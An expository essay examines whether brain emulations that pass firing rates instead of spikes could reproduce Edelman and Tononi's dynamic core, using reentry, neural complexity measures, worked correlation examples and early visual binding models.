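# Whether firing rates alone could reproduce Edelman and Tononi's dynamic core

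## The dynamic core, firing rates and the question for brain emulation

The neuroscientists Gerald Edelman and Giulio Tononi proposed the dynamic core hypothesis in the late 1990s to explain how brain activity gives rise to conscious experience. They hold that experience depends on a shifting cluster of neuronal groups, mainly in the cortex (the folded outer layer of the brain) and the thalamus (a relay structure beneath it). The activity of these groups stays coordinated for a fraction of a second and then gives way to another arrangement. The core is a process with no fixed location, so a group of neurons can belong to it at one moment and drop out the next.

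Brain emulation is the attempt to build a computer model of a particular brain that works the way the original does. Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses, and a tempting way to simplify the model is to leave out the individual pulses and keep only how often neurons fire. The question is whether such a model could still have a dynamic core, or whether a dynamic core needs pulses coordinated to the millisecond. Edelman's and Tononi's own texts offer some support for each answer.

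### The two parts of the hypothesis

In *Consciousness and complexity*, Tononi and Edelman (1998) propose that a group of neurons contributes directly to experience only if it belongs to a functional cluster that reaches high integration within hundreds of milliseconds and is highly differentiated.

A functional cluster is a set of units whose activities depend on one another much more than on anything outside the set. Integration is how far the units' joint activity departs from what independent units would produce. A differentiated cluster can enter a very large number of distinct states. Tononi and Edelman measure this with neural complexity, which is high when small parts of a system act fairly independently while large parts depend on one another. The time limit is part of the claim, so a cluster that took several seconds to integrate would not qualify.

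Both conditions start from introspection. According to the review *Consciousness and complexity: a consilience of evidence* (2021), each experience is a single scene and differs from an enormous number of others the person might have had. Tononi and Edelman look for a neural process with the same two properties. Neither property is enough alone. A thousand unconnected neurons have a vast repertoire of joint states but no integration. The opposite failure, integration without a large repertoire, may occur under the anaesthetic propofol. Edelman and Gally (2013), in *Reentry*, report the argument that propofol locks the cortex and thalamus into widespread slow oscillations, so that different areas can no longer do different things. Activity there is well integrated, but the patient is unconscious.

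The usual unit of the theory is the neuronal group, a local population of hundreds to thousands of strongly connected neurons. In his abstract in the Swartz Foundation's *Toward Animal Models of Attention and Consciousness*, Tononi writes that consciousness arises from interactions among groups that are both integrated and specialised, not from brain cells as such. This matters for the question about rates because, if the group is the unit, the theory depends on how active each group is and not on which of its neurons fired a particular pulse.

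### Reentry

Reentry pulls the groups together. It is the ongoing exchange of signals in both directions between brain areas along many parallel connections. Edelman had proposed it as a general mechanism of the cortex by 1978, well before he and Tononi proposed the dynamic core.

Reentry is easy to confuse with feedback, and Edelman and Gally carefully distinguish the two. In control theory, feedback means error correction. A thermostat compares a room's temperature with the set temperature and sends the difference along a fixed path to the heater. Reentry has no set target and no dedicated return path for errors. Signals run both ways at once over many routes, and what a signal means to the animal depends on the animal's past experience, whereas a thermostat's designer determines what its signal means.

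Their exact definition is that reentry occurs when two local populations of excitatory neurons (neurons that make their targets more likely to fire) stimulate each other at the same time. Edelman and Gally add that no individual neuron in one population needs a reciprocal link with any specific neuron in the other. Two areas can form a loop even if neuron *a* in the first projects to neuron *b* in the second, while a different neuron in the second, *c*, projects back to *d* in the first.

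Taken literally, this definition fits a simple rate model, in which one number represents each area's activity and each number continuously pushes up the other. But when Edelman and Gally discuss what would travel along the fibres, they mention both the timing and the rate of the pulses. They also sketch a mechanism that depends on timing. If the incoming fibres end mainly on local inhibitory neurons, a burst of firing at one site will briefly silence the other, and the alternation could produce the synchronous oscillations that experimenters record across distant areas. They offer this as a hypothesis about wiring that nobody had yet traced in enough detail to check.

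### Spikes and three kinds of firing rate

The pulse, called a spike or action potential, lasts about a millisecond. It runs down a neuron's output fibre and makes the endings release a chemical signal onto other neurons. Spikes look much alike, so they differ mainly in when they happen. Brette (2015), in *Philosophy of the Spike*, treats a spike as a discrete event whose time is the moment of chemical release. That time can matter to the receiving neuron. An introductory page from EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, explains that several spikes arriving close together may push a neuron to the voltage at which it fires its own spike. The same spikes spread over a longer period may not, because the voltage leaks away between them.

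A firing rate is an average over spikes, and Brette distinguishes three ways to take it.

The single-neuron firing rate is one neuron's spike count divided by the length of a stated time window. For example, eight spikes in half a second give a rate of 16 spikes per second.

To get the trial average, an experimenter might show an animal the same picture a hundred times, record the same neuron each time, and work out how likely the neuron is to fire at each moment after the picture appears.

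The population rate comes from counting across neurons in a short interval. Gerstner (2000), in *Population Dynamics of Spiking Neurons*, defines it as

A(t) = n / (N × Δt)

where N is the number of neurons in the population and n is the number of spikes they fire between t and t + Δt, with Δt very small.

All three are measured in spikes per second, but they are very different quantities. Suppose 100 neurons each fire ten times in one second. Their spikes could fall at scattered moments, or they could come in volleys, with all 100 neurons firing within the same 5 milliseconds once every 100 milliseconds and staying silent in between. Each neuron's rate over the second is 10 per second either way, so the two cases have identical lists of single-neuron rates. They differ when spikes are counted across the population in 200 intervals of 5 milliseconds. Scattered firing puts about 5 spikes in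 each interval, a steady population rate of roughly 10 per second. Volleys put 100 spikes in each of ten intervals, a population rate of 200 per second, and none in the other 190.

Averaging over trials leaves a peak where volleys come at the same moment after every presentation, but smears out volleys whose timing drifts from trial to trial. An animal also cannot use a trial average directly. *Variability of Spike Trains and Neural Codes*, a chapter in the textbook Neuronal Dynamics, gives the example of a frog trying to catch a fly. The frog cannot wait for the fly to repeat its flight path a hundred times.

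The population rate preserves the synchrony of a volley if it is measured over short enough intervals. With intervals of 100 milliseconds, volleys and scattered firing both give a rate of 10 per second. At any interval, the population rate omits which neurons fired. If a group of 100 neurons fires successive volleys of 50 spikes, the population rate is the same whether the same 50 neurons fire every time or two halves of the group take turns.

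Many rate models fail on the length of the interval by construction. The classic one, which Hugh Wilson and Jack Cowan published in the early 1970s, has in simplified form the equation

τ dA/dt = −A + g(input)

In the Wilson–Cowan equation, the activity A of a population drifts towards a level g that depends on its input, at a speed set by the time constant τ. In the original derivation, τ comes from averaging the raw activity over a sliding window. Neuronal Dynamics' *Fast Transients and Rate Models* explains that the averaged variable therefore stays smooth even where the raw activity jumps. Gerstner shows that a population of spiking neurons can respond almost instantly to a change in input, and that its activity swings between zero and a very high value when all its neurons fire together, neither of which the equation can reproduce.

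Gerstner derives a different equation for the same population rate, A(t), that covers both the sudden jumps and the synchronised state, so the fault does not lie with population rates as such. The equation is exact for a very large population of identical neurons. Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe (2026), in *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, review a newer method that describes an infinite population of one idealised kind of neuron exactly, using the firing rate and the mean voltage. Including the voltage lets the method follow fast transients that a description by rate alone may miss. Gerstner and van Hemmen (1993), in *How to Describe Neuronal Activity*, were less encouraging. They found that mean firing rates suffice only if the active neurons fire incoherently. When neurons fire together, the activity of whole ensembles can in principle still serve, but the interactions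 between ensembles become so nonlinear that Gerstner and van Hemmen preferred to keep the spikes. Their preference is partly a matter of convenience and does not rule out a description by ensemble activity.

Edelman and Gally credit reentrant circuits with winner-take-all competition, activity that outlasts its stimulus, and spontaneous rhythms. The slow equations can also produce similar behavior. Bossard and colleagues say that Wilson–Cowan models capture competition between excitation and inhibition, several stable states, and oscillations. This doesn't show that such a model would integrate quickly enough, or have a large enough repertoire, to count as a core.

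### What present emulations keep

A rate-coded emulation simulates a particular brain using units that pass on firing rates instead of individual spikes. The units may be single neurons, each with its own rate, or whole populations, each with a population rate. Both are called rate coding, but they are very different proposals, as the volley example should make clear.

A rate-coded model of a brain may not count as an emulation. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reserve that word for a model that matches a brain's outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. They call a model that matches the outputs in some other way a simulation. By this definition, a rate-coded model is an emulation if firing rates are among the causes of the brain's next state, but not if they only summarize those causes.

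Most of the largest models use simple spiking neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues rank models of the neuron by accuracy, with firing-rate units near the bottom, then single-point spiking neurons, then neurons with several electrical compartments. The human-scale work they describe uses single-point spiking neurons. One simulation has 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, and each neuron is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit, whose voltage builds up with input, leaks away, and resets after a spike. It ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, and its wiring came from brain scans because nobody has a synapse-by-synapse map of a human brain. *CerebroSim* (2026) presents a whole-brain simulator at the scale of 100 trillion synapses. Rates appeal mostly because they require less computing. Bossard and colleagues cite a spiking model of one human hemisphere that needs about 200 core-hours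 to simulate ten seconds of activity, whereas a population model replaces all the neurons in a region with a handful of averages. Zanichelli and colleagues say that which details a faithful emulation requires is still an open question. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring circuit models on whether they predict changes in both firing rate and synchrony. A model with slow averaged rates could pass only the firing-rate part of that test.

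If Edelman and Tononi are right, an emulation without a dynamic core would have no experiences, however closely its behaviour matched that of the person it copied. Many philosophers hold that a being's moral status depends at least partly on whether it can have experiences, so the choice between rates and spikes could affect whether switching off an emulation harms anyone. Zanichelli and colleagues explicitly exclude consciousness and ethics from their survey.

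### Computing the measures and producing the process

"Could firing rates reproduce the core?" can mean two things, and people who answer one of them may think they have answered the other.

One version of the question is whether we can calculate integration and complexity from a record of firing rates, taken from a living brain or a model, and find the high values that the theory requires. These measures are statistics over the joint states of a set of units, so we can calculate them from rates as readily as from spikes.

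The question can also be whether firing rates could produce a dynamic core. If a system's units exchange only rates, will that exchange bind them into a differentiated cluster within hundreds of milliseconds?

Carrying information for an outside observer does not give a quantity a causal role. Brette illustrates this with an example meant for a related dispute. Neurons in the visual cortex fire more for bars at some angles than at others, and people often conclude that the brain uses firing rate to represent the angle. But the blood oxygen level in that area also varies with the angle, and nobody thinks the brain computes with blood oxygen. Similarly, for the dynamic core, one could measure blood oxygen across a conscious person's brain, calculate high integration from it, and learn something true about that brain, but it would not follow that a machine whose parts exchanged simulated oxygen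 levels had a core.

Brette thinks firing rates do poorly on the causal question. A rate-based model can stand in for a realistic spiking one only if averages obey laws of their own, as temperature and pressure do for a gas, and Brette finds little evidence that the brain meets the strict conditions for this. Bossard and colleagues apply a looser standard. They point out that for many purposes reproducing every spike sequence is neither possible nor the right test, and that a model's adequacy depends on the quantity it has to explain. The dynamic core hypothesis requires rather little in this respect, namely fast integration and a large repertoire, and a rate model might supply both while getting a great deal of perception wrong.

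At baseline, a typical neuron hardly fires often enough to have a rate, in the sense of a spike count, within the time the core has to form. Zanichelli and colleagues give typical baseline rates of 0.5 to 4 spikes per second for neurons in the human cortex and hippocampus. A window of 250 milliseconds therefore contains one spike on average at the top of that range and usually none at the bottom. The textbook chapter on neural codes argues similarly that because people recognise a scene within a few hundred milliseconds, through several stages of processing, the visual system has no time to average at each stage.

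A computer model can avoid this problem by storing a rate for a neuron, such as 3.7 spikes per second, at every instant without counting spikes. But that number is then closer to a probability of firing than to anything the neuron has sent its neighbours by that point. A population rate can be followed over short intervals, though noisily, because a thousand neurons each firing at 4 spikes per second together produce about 20 spikes every 5 milliseconds. This is a reason to expect that if any rate can carry a core, it will be the population rate.

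Conversely, a system might have the right process, but an observer who averages over the wrong interval could compute low values and miss it. Tononi's later integrated information theory includes a rule for choosing the interval.

### How synchronous is "synchronous"?

As defined, the dynamic core hypothesis does not require precise spikes. Its units are groups of neurons, they must become integrated within hundreds of milliseconds, and reentry links populations without specifying which cells connect.

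Yet the same authors repeatedly use synchrony to explain what reentry does. Edelman and Gally write that reentry binds the features of a scene by synchronising and integrating activity in different regions, and they cite evidence that synchronous exchanges among distant groups accompany unified conscious scenes. They also mention a suggestion that the conduction speeds of fibres between thalamus and cortex adjust so that widely separated areas can be active in synchrony. Such an adjustment would be hard to explain if small differences in arrival time did not matter. Ten years earlier, Edelman had written that reentry favours "synchronously active circuits across widely distributed brain areas", in a passage quoted in Closer to Truth's *Edelman's Neural Darwinism and Reentrant Neural Circuitry*. He offered this as a solution to the binding problem, which is how areas that separately handle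 colour, shape and movement produce one scene with no supervisor to put it together.

Part of the conflict comes from the word "synchronous". Edelman and Gally's review uses it both for networks whose overall levels of activity rise and fall together, which brain scanners detect over several seconds, and for the large-scale rhythms that scalp electrodes detect. Neither is the same as spike synchrony, in which different neurons fire within a few milliseconds of one another more often than their rates predict. A slow rate model can reproduce levels that rise and fall together, and a population rate over short intervals can follow a fast rhythm or even a volley. The population rate fails to capture only synchrony among particular neurons inside a group, and the definition of reentry gives no role to particular neurons. The propofol case is a further reason for care, because a great deal of synchrony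 accompanies the loss of consciousness.

It is more natural to read the texts as treating millisecond synchrony as the way brains happen to build a core, though they could also be read as making it part of what a core is. Tononi and Edelman's 1998 conditions for a group of neurons to contribute to experience mention integration, time and differentiation, while the passages about synchrony mostly describe a mechanism or report evidence for one. If that is right, another mechanism would do just as well if it were equally fast and left an equally large repertoire of states. The definitions don't settle whether a network wired like the cortex and thalamus would have such a mechanism if its units exchanged only firing rates.

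## Neural complexity calculated from activity levels

Several years before Tononi and Edelman proposed the dynamic core, they and the neuroscientist Olaf Sporns introduced neural complexity, or C_N, which measures integration and differentiation together, in *A measure for brain complexity* (1994). Areas of the brain differ in their anatomy and in what they do, yet the brain acts as a whole when an animal perceives something or moves. Tononi, Sporns and Edelman wanted a number that would be high only when both are true.

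The calculation starts from a table with one column for each unit and one row for each observation. A unit can be a neuron, a neuronal group or a brain area, and the entries can be spike counts, firing rates, voltages or blood-flow readings. The length of the interval each entry covers affects what a high complexity value means for the timing of spikes.

### From a table of activity to C_N

Entropy, H, measures how unpredictable something is. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and two independent fair coins have 2 bits in total. A pair glued together so that both coins always land the same way up has only 1 bit.

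*Functional Clustering* (Tononi, McIntosh and colleagues, 1998) suggests a way to picture this for brain scans. A scan that records activity at N places is a point in an N-dimensional space, and a set of scans is a cloud of points. Entropy measures the volume of the cloud, which is larger when the places vary independently than when they depend on each other.

Counting how often each joint state occurs is hopeless for more than a few units, since 32 units that are either on or off already have more than four billion joint states. Researchers often assume instead that the activity follows a multidimensional Gaussian distribution, the many-variable version of the bell curve. Then they need only the covariance matrix, a table of how much each unit varies and how far each pair of units varies together:

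H(X) = ½ ln[(2πe)^N |COV(X)|]

Here |COV(X)| is the determinant of the matrix, a single number that shrinks as the units become more correlated. The natural logarithm gives an answer in nats, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits.

The mutual information between two sets of units, A and B, is the entropy they have in common:

MI(A; B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A, B)

Mutual information is zero if the sets are independent. For two Gaussian units, it is about 0.03 bits at a correlation of 0.2 and about 1.2 bits at a correlation of 0.9.

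Integration extends the same idea to any number of units. It is the sum of the units' separate entropies minus the entropy of the whole system:

I(X) = Σ H(xᵢ) − H(X)

In the Gaussian case this reduces to −½ ln |CORR(X)|, where CORR(X) is the table of correlations, so the correlations between pairs settle everything.

High integration by itself is a poor sign of a core. Imagine 100 on/off units that all copy the same coin. Their integration is 99 bits, the most that 100 such units can have, but the system has only two states. C_N deals with this by comparing subsets of different sizes:

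C_N(X) = Σ ⟨MI(Xₖ; X − Xₖ)⟩, for k from 1 to N/2

Neural complexity is calculated by averaging the mutual information between each subset of k units and the rest of the system, then adding up these averages for every k up to half the system's size.

Among the 100 copies, any subset of one to fifty units shares exactly 1 bit with the rest, so C_N is 50 bits. If the units were independent, it would be zero. A subset of k on/off units can share at most k bits with the rest, so the maximum is 1 + 2 + … + 50, or 1,275 bits, and C_N for a completely dependent system is low by comparison. To get near the maximum, large subsets must share much more than small ones do, which requires units that carry different information and still constrain one another. *Generalized decomposition of multivariate information* gives a second form of the measure, which compares the average integration of small subsets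 with their proportional share of the whole system's integration. Complexity is high when small subsets have much less integration than their share.

For 32 units, the full calculation runs over more than two billion subsets. A cheaper approximation needs only one term per unit:

C(X) = H(X) − Σ H(xᵢ | X − xᵢ)

Each term after the minus sign is the uncertainty that remains about one unit when all the others are known. Subtracting these terms leaves the uncertainty that the units share. For three independent coins, C(X) is 3 − 3 = 0 bits. For three copies of one coin, it is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If two coins are independent and a third unit shows whether they match, C(X) is 2 − 0 = 2 bits, because any two of the three units are independent but together determine the third. C_N is 1 bit in both of the last two cases, so the approximation can rank systems differently from C(X).

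### The boundary of a functional cluster

A core also needs a boundary, and C_N does not find one. Tononi and colleagues use the cluster index for this, which is the integration inside a set of units divided by the set's mutual information with everything else:

CI = I(Xₖ) / MI(Xₖ; X − Xₖ)

Because both quantities grow with the size of the set, but at different rates, they first divide each by its average in a comparison system. That system has the same number of units and the same total integration, but all its pairs are equally correlated. After this correction, an index near 1 means there is no boundary, and a much higher one indicates a functional cluster.

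Tononi and colleagues tested the index on two artificial systems of 11 Gaussian units, with 1,000 samples from each. In one, the correlation across all pairs averaged 0.32, and the index stayed close to 1. In the other, units 1 to 6 were correlated, most strongly at unit 1, and units 7 to 11 were unrelated to any other unit. Units 1 to 6 had an index of 47, and the next 20 subsets in the ranking all consisted of those six units plus a few others. Within a cluster, the mutual information between each unit and the other members shows which units are central and which are peripheral. An exhaustive search is practical for one or two dozen units at most. For larger systems, Tononi and colleagues suggest sampling perhaps 10,000 subsets of each size and improving on the best.

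They then applied the index to PET scans, which track blood flow, taken while healthy people and eight people with chronic schizophrenia performed cognitive tasks. They found evidence of clusters, and the regions that were central differed between the two groups. These scans average blood flow over tens of seconds, so they could not show a cluster forming within hundreds of milliseconds, and Tononi and colleagues discuss using the index with faster methods. Still, two of the people who proposed the dynamic core were evidently willing to look for functional clusters in data that contain only slow changes in activity levels.

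### Networks that have no spikes

The measures can also be high in a model whose units never produce a spike. De Lucia, Bottaccio and colleagues, in *A topological approach to neural complexity*, use a simple linear network of this sort:

X(t+1) = C·X(t) + R(t)

Each unit's next activity level is a weighted sum of its neighbours' present levels plus Gaussian noise. X(t) lists the levels at step t, C holds the connection strengths, and R(t) is the noise, drawn afresh at each step. If three units all connect to one another and each connection passes on a third of the sender's level, the correlation between each pair settles at 1/6, and the neural complexity C(X) is about 0.05 bits.

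Sporns, Tononi and Edelman (2000) used a richer version of this model in *Theoretical Neuroanatomy* to find out what kind of wiring produces high complexity. Their networks had 32 units and 256 connections, about a quarter of the possible number. A computer search repeatedly altered the wiring and kept the variants with the highest complexity. The resulting networks had densely connected groups of units, with sparser connections in both directions between the groups. Sporns and his colleagues also built linear networks from the known pathways of the macaque monkey's visual cortex and the cat's cortex, with one unit for each area. These also had high complexity, and their wiring resembled that of the networks the search had produced. The simulations in *A measure for brain complexity* had already linked high C_N to strong local connections within neuronal groups, patchy connections between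 groups and many reciprocal pathways.

Reentry takes place through reciprocal pathways between groups. Here, those pathways produce high complexity in units that exchange only activity levels, which clearly shows that high measured complexity doesn't require coordinated spikes.

It does much less to show that rates could produce a core. De Lucia and colleagues calculate the complexity of their network from its wiring diagram, without running it. To a first approximation, the complexity depends only on the number of units and links, and the arrangement of the links makes a smaller difference. They say that their model is a first step and does not represent any realistic brain. A stable linear network has a single resting state. Noise pushes the units away from it and the connections spread the disturbance, but if the noise stops, the activity dies away. Such a network therefore cannot settle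 into one of several competing patterns, as Edelman and Gally say reentrant circuits can. The model's time steps also have no fixed length in milliseconds, so it cannot show whether real brain areas could integrate quickly enough by exchanging activity levels.

Recordings from people that don't resolve individual spikes also link complexity with consciousness. The 2021 review *Consciousness and complexity* gathered 182 studies of complexity in brain signals, most of them recorded with scalp electrodes (EEG) or functional brain scanners. Wherever researchers compared conscious with unconscious states, complexity was higher in the conscious ones. The studies used many different measures, including some that stimulate the cortex and score its response. Such signals still depend partly on timing, though. A scalp electrode picks up currents only when many neurons act together, so fast coordination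 may help to create the signal.

### The same neurons at 200 milliseconds and at 1 millisecond

Suppose that several neurons share a firing rate, which takes a new random value every 200 milliseconds. Its mean is 20 spikes per second and its standard deviation is 5. Given the rate, each neuron fires at random moments, independently of the others, so nothing coordinates the individual spikes. If someone counts spikes in windows of T seconds, for any T up to 0.2, the correlation between two neurons' counts is

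25T / (20 + 25T)

The 25 is the square of the rate's standard deviation and reflects changes in the rate that the neurons share. The 20 reflects the independent randomness of each neuron's spikes. In 200 milliseconds a neuron fires four spikes on average. Random firing contributes 4 to the variance of the count and the shared rate changes contribute 1, so the correlation is 0.2. In a 1-millisecond window, random firing accounts for nearly all the variance, and the correlation is 0.00125.

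With the Gaussian formulas, three of these neurons have a C(X) of about 0.07 bits when their spikes are counted in 200-millisecond windows, and about 3 millionths of a bit when the same spikes are counted in 1-millisecond windows. Adding up 200 of the short windows still gives less than a thousandth of a bit, because C(X) measures only dependence within a window and so leaves out dependence between windows. If one neuron fires a lot early on, the shared rate is probably high, so the other neurons will probably also fire more over the next 150 milliseconds.

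These neurons do not influence one another. Tononi and colleagues state explicitly that integration measures interaction only if the system is isolated or the correlated input from outside stays constant. A common rate imposed from outside breaks that condition and makes I(X) and C(X) positive without reentry.

Two neurons could instead each fire at a constant rate of 20 spikes per second, with 10% of their spikes occurring at exactly the same moments, perhaps because a third neuron triggers both. Their spike counts have a correlation of 0.1 in windows of either length. Spike jitter, which shifts each spike by a small random time, distinguishes the two cases. If every spike moves by up to 10 milliseconds in either direction, most of the shared pairs still land in the same 200-millisecond window, and the correlation there is about 0.097. In 1-millisecond windows, it falls to about 0.005.

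In long windows, a shared rate can produce the same correlation as shared spikes. If the rate's standard deviation is 3.3 spikes per second instead of 5, the correlation at 200 milliseconds is also 0.1. The counts would be slightly more variable than in the shared-spike case, but the Gaussian versions of I(X) and C(X) depend only on correlations, so they would be the same. At that window length, these measures can't be used to tell whether the neurons share a fluctuating rate or share spikes.

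A model that kept only the two constant rates, both 20, would lose the dependence between the neurons, because constants cannot vary together. If the model used the rates to generate random spikes, the two neurons would fire independently. A modeller could restore the correlation at 200 milliseconds by making the rates fluctuate together, but the real neurons' rates do not fluctuate this way. A population rate over 1-millisecond intervals would preserve the shared spikes if both neurons were in the same group.

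Neurons can also be precisely timed relative to each other when their spike counts over long windows are almost uncorrelated. Suppose that two neurons each fire 20 times per second, and that they fire in the same millisecond 2 more times per second than chance predicts. Each also fires less than usual around 10 milliseconds before and after the other's spikes, which removes 1 pairing per second at each of those delays. The correlation between their spike counts is 0.1 in 1-millisecond windows but about 0.005 in 200-millisecond windows, because the longer windows include the missing pairings, which nearly cancel the extra coincidences. Rhythmic firing tends to produce a similar pattern in a cross-correlogram, a graph of how often one neuron fires at each delay before or after another, with a peak at zero delay and troughs on either side.

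| What links the two neurons | Correlation at 200 ms | Correlation at 1 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Shared rate, standard deviation 5 per second | 0.2 | 0.00125 |
| Shared rate, standard deviation 3.3 per second | 0.1 | 0.0006 |
| 10% of spikes in common | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The same, after jitter of up to 10 ms | 0.097 | 0.005 |
| Peak at zero delay with troughs that cancel it | 0.005 | 0.1 |

The dynamic core must become integrated within hundreds of milliseconds, so windows of about 200 milliseconds are a natural choice for measuring it. At that length, the measures give nearly the same values for exact and jittered spikes. A rate-coded emulation could therefore match a brain's measured integration without millisecond coordination. The brain itself might still need that coordination to reach the same value, because its correlation may come from shared spikes.

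### Time lags and causal density

C_N and C(X) compare units at the same moment, but signals take time to travel, so both measures can miss interactions. In a two-unit loop under De Lucia and colleagues' rule, each unit passes half its level to the other at every step and receives its own noise. Once the network has settled, the correlation between the two units at any given step is exactly zero. Unit 1's level comes from its own latest noise, unit 2's noise from one step earlier, its own noise from two steps earlier, and so on. Unit 2's level comes from the remaining noise terms, so the two levels have none in common. I(X) and C(X) are therefore both zero, even though the units drive each other.

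Comparing one unit's level with the other's next level reveals the exchange, since the correlation between them is 0.5. Averaging each unit's level over two steps also reveals it, since the averages have a correlation of 0.5 and an integration of about 0.2 bits. So a longer window can reveal an exchange that a shorter one misses, although it can also hide precise timing.

Causal density uses the lags directly, through Granger causality, a statistical test of whether one unit's past helps to predict another unit's future beyond what the second unit's own past predicts. Causal density is the number of significant links divided by the number of possible ones, N(N − 1). In the two-unit loop, adding the other unit's past reduces the variance of the prediction error from 1.25 to 1. With enough data, both links are significant and causal density is 1, its maximum.

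Causal density is low for independent units, because their pasts don't help predict one another, and for units in perfect lockstep, because another unit's past adds no information to a unit's own. It can therefore detect activity between these extremes, which C_N was designed to find. In *Dynamical Complexity in Small-World Networks of Spiking Neurons*, Shanahan chose it over the alternatives to study simulated spiking networks with dense clusters and a few connections between them, because lagged observations are more sensitive to signs of segregation and integration that are spread over time. A weighted version gives stronger links more influence instead of counting all significant links equally.

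Barrett and Seth (2011), in *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data*, developed another measure that uses a time lag. It is based on how much better a whole system's present state predicts its past state than its parts do separately. For the two-unit loop, it is about 0.4 bits at a lag of one step. At a lag of two steps it is zero, because each unit's noise has returned to it and the units separately predict their own pasts as well as the whole loop does. A researcher who used only a two-step lag would wrongly conclude that the loop integrates no information.

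The choice between lagged measures also matters. Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, compared causal density with five measures of integrated information, including Barrett and Seth's, on linear networks of eight units. No two of the six agreed in every analysis, although some seemed to track a balance of segregation and integration.

None of these measures proves a causal link. If an unrecorded area sends a signal to one unit and the same signal to another unit 10 milliseconds later, the first unit's past activity will help predict the second's future activity, though neither unit affects the other. Lagged measures also need short time windows. If signals cross between two areas in 10 milliseconds and each entry in the table covers 200 milliseconds, most of the exchange falls within a single entry, and the direction of influence is hard to recover. Single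 neurons fire too rarely to give useful rates in windows that short, so a lagged analysis of rates would usually need population rates.

### Stationarity and the bell curve

Every calculation so far assumes that the system is stationary, meaning that its pattern of variation stays the same throughout the recording. Barrett and Seth's measure gives a single value for a stationary stretch of data, and Tononi and colleagues also assume stationarity for I(X) and the cluster index. But Tononi and Edelman describe a core whose membership keeps changing.

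The conflict is worst with long windows. The determinant of a covariance matrix is zero unless there are more observations than units, so 32 units need at least 33 windows, and a reliable estimate needs many more. At 200 milliseconds each, 33 windows take 6.6 seconds, during which the core could rearrange itself many times. A high value might then reflect an average over a series of different cores. Researchers can instead collect windows at the same moment after the stimulus in repeated trials, but then they must assume that the same core forms each time.

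The Gaussian assumption also causes errors. Tononi and colleagues note that it discards nonlinear dependence. In the example of two coins and a unit that shows whether they match, no pair of units is correlated, so the Gaussian formula gives an integration of zero instead of the true 1 bit. The formula can also give too high a value. In a 1-millisecond window a neuron fires once or not at all, so its spike counts are far from Gaussian. For two neurons with 20 spikes per second and a correlation of 0.1, the formula gives about 0.007 bits of mutual information, roughly twice the correct value for on/off data.

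The complexity of Gaussian units also rises without limit as they approach complete dependence. For three equally correlated units, C(X) is about 1.6 bits at a correlation of 0.9 and 3.2 bits at 0.99. Three copies of one coin never exceed 1 bit because a coin has only two states, a limit that continuous levels don't have. In a model built from smooth rates, nearly identical rates could therefore produce a high complexity that has little to do with differentiation. Zamora-López, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Functional complexity emerging from anatomical constraints in the brain*, also stress the limitations of the 1994 measure. They prefer a measure that compares the distribution of correlations between pairs of units with an even spread of values.

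Complexity and integration can be estimated without assuming that the data follow a bell curve. *K-th Nearest Neighbor (KNN) Entropy Estimates of Complexity and Integration* reports estimates of both from the distances between neighbouring data points, using EEG from people at rest and after a stimulus. This method still needs enough comparable observations.

### How finely to divide the states

The most basic objection to these measures is that entropy depends on how finely one divides a system's states. Suppose an oscillator is equally likely to be at any point in its cycle. Its entropy is 2 bits if the cycle is divided into 4 equal parts and 10 bits if it is divided into 1,024, and finer divisions increase it without limit. The Gaussian formula avoids an infinite answer by using differential entropy, but Mediano and colleagues point out that this quantity changes with the units of measurement.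 It can also be negative.

The units of measurement do not affect C_N. Barrett and Seth explain that differences between entropies stay well defined for continuous variables, and I(X), mutual information, C_N and C(X) are all such differences. Recording rates in spikes per minute instead of spikes per second changes the entropy H but not these four quantities.

The choice of variables matters more. One example is a network of N on/off neurons in which every neuron receives the same weighted sum of all the outputs. The weights are 2, 4, 8 and so on, so each pattern of outputs gives a different sum. One can describe a neuron's state by the sum it receives or by the on/off output it then sends, and both descriptions give identical behaviour from the same starting point. But an early version of Φ, the measure in Tononi's later integrated information theory, is N bits if the states are the sums,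 which are graded levels, and at most 2 bits if they are the spike-like outputs.

C_N and causal density also depend on the choice of variables. Tononi and Edelman use C_N to compare systems, so this is less damaging than it would be if they had proposed C_N as the amount of experience a system has. A comparison can be sound as long as the units and time windows are the same for both systems, so a researcher comparing an emulation with the brain it copies has to fix them before calculating anything. If the brain's entries are spike counts over 200 milliseconds and the emulation's are smooth rates updated every millisecond, the noise in the counts lowers the brain's correlations, and its complexity could differ from the emulation's even if the underlying rates were identical.

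The definition of C_N doesn't determine the right time window. The time limit on forming a core sets a maximum length for the window but no minimum. Under integrated information theory, the right grain is the one at which the system has the most causal power.

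## Visual models whose units carry a rate and a phase

Sporns, Tononi and Edelman searched for networks with high complexity, but these networks performed no task, so integration among their units could not affect performance. Between 1989 and 2004, Edelman and his collaborators also built models of the visual system in which reentry serves a function. Two of these models do not simulate individual spikes. Each of their units has a firing rate and a phase, a number representing when the unit's group fires relative to other groups.

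### Binding as a job for reentry

The models must solve the binding problem by joining the colour, shape and movement of each object. Edelman (1993), in *Neural Darwinism*, argues that reentry achieves this kind of integration and says it takes 50 to 500 milliseconds.

Leif Finkel and Edelman built an early model in 1989, with three visual areas, over 222,000 units and 8.5 million connections. It reproduced illusory contours, the edges that people see where a drawing has none. Edelman cites this work as evidence that reentry can create new responses and resolve conflicts between areas. Neither function obviously needs precise timing, since one area can override another's response by making that area's units more or less active.

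Binding is harder to do with rates. Suppose one area has a unit for red and a unit for green, another has a unit for diamonds and a unit for squares, and none of them registers position. A red diamond beside a green square turns on all four units at the same rates as a green diamond beside a red square. The two scenes produce different activity if the units for each object's color and shape fire together, and the units for the two objects fire at different moments.

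Edelman's group first tried this with single cells. Sporns, Tononi and Edelman's 1991 model follows individual active cells in 1-millisecond steps. In one test, two identical patterns of vertical bars overlapped and moved in different directions. About 150 milliseconds after the patterns appeared, the groups that preferred rightward motion were active for some 10 milliseconds, then fell silent while the groups responding to the other pattern became active. Each group's connections were much shorter than the patterns, so reentry must have linked distant groups through the ones in between. Edelman reports that the correlations disappeared when the modellers disrupted the reentrant connections. The linking also required the connections to change strength rapidly.

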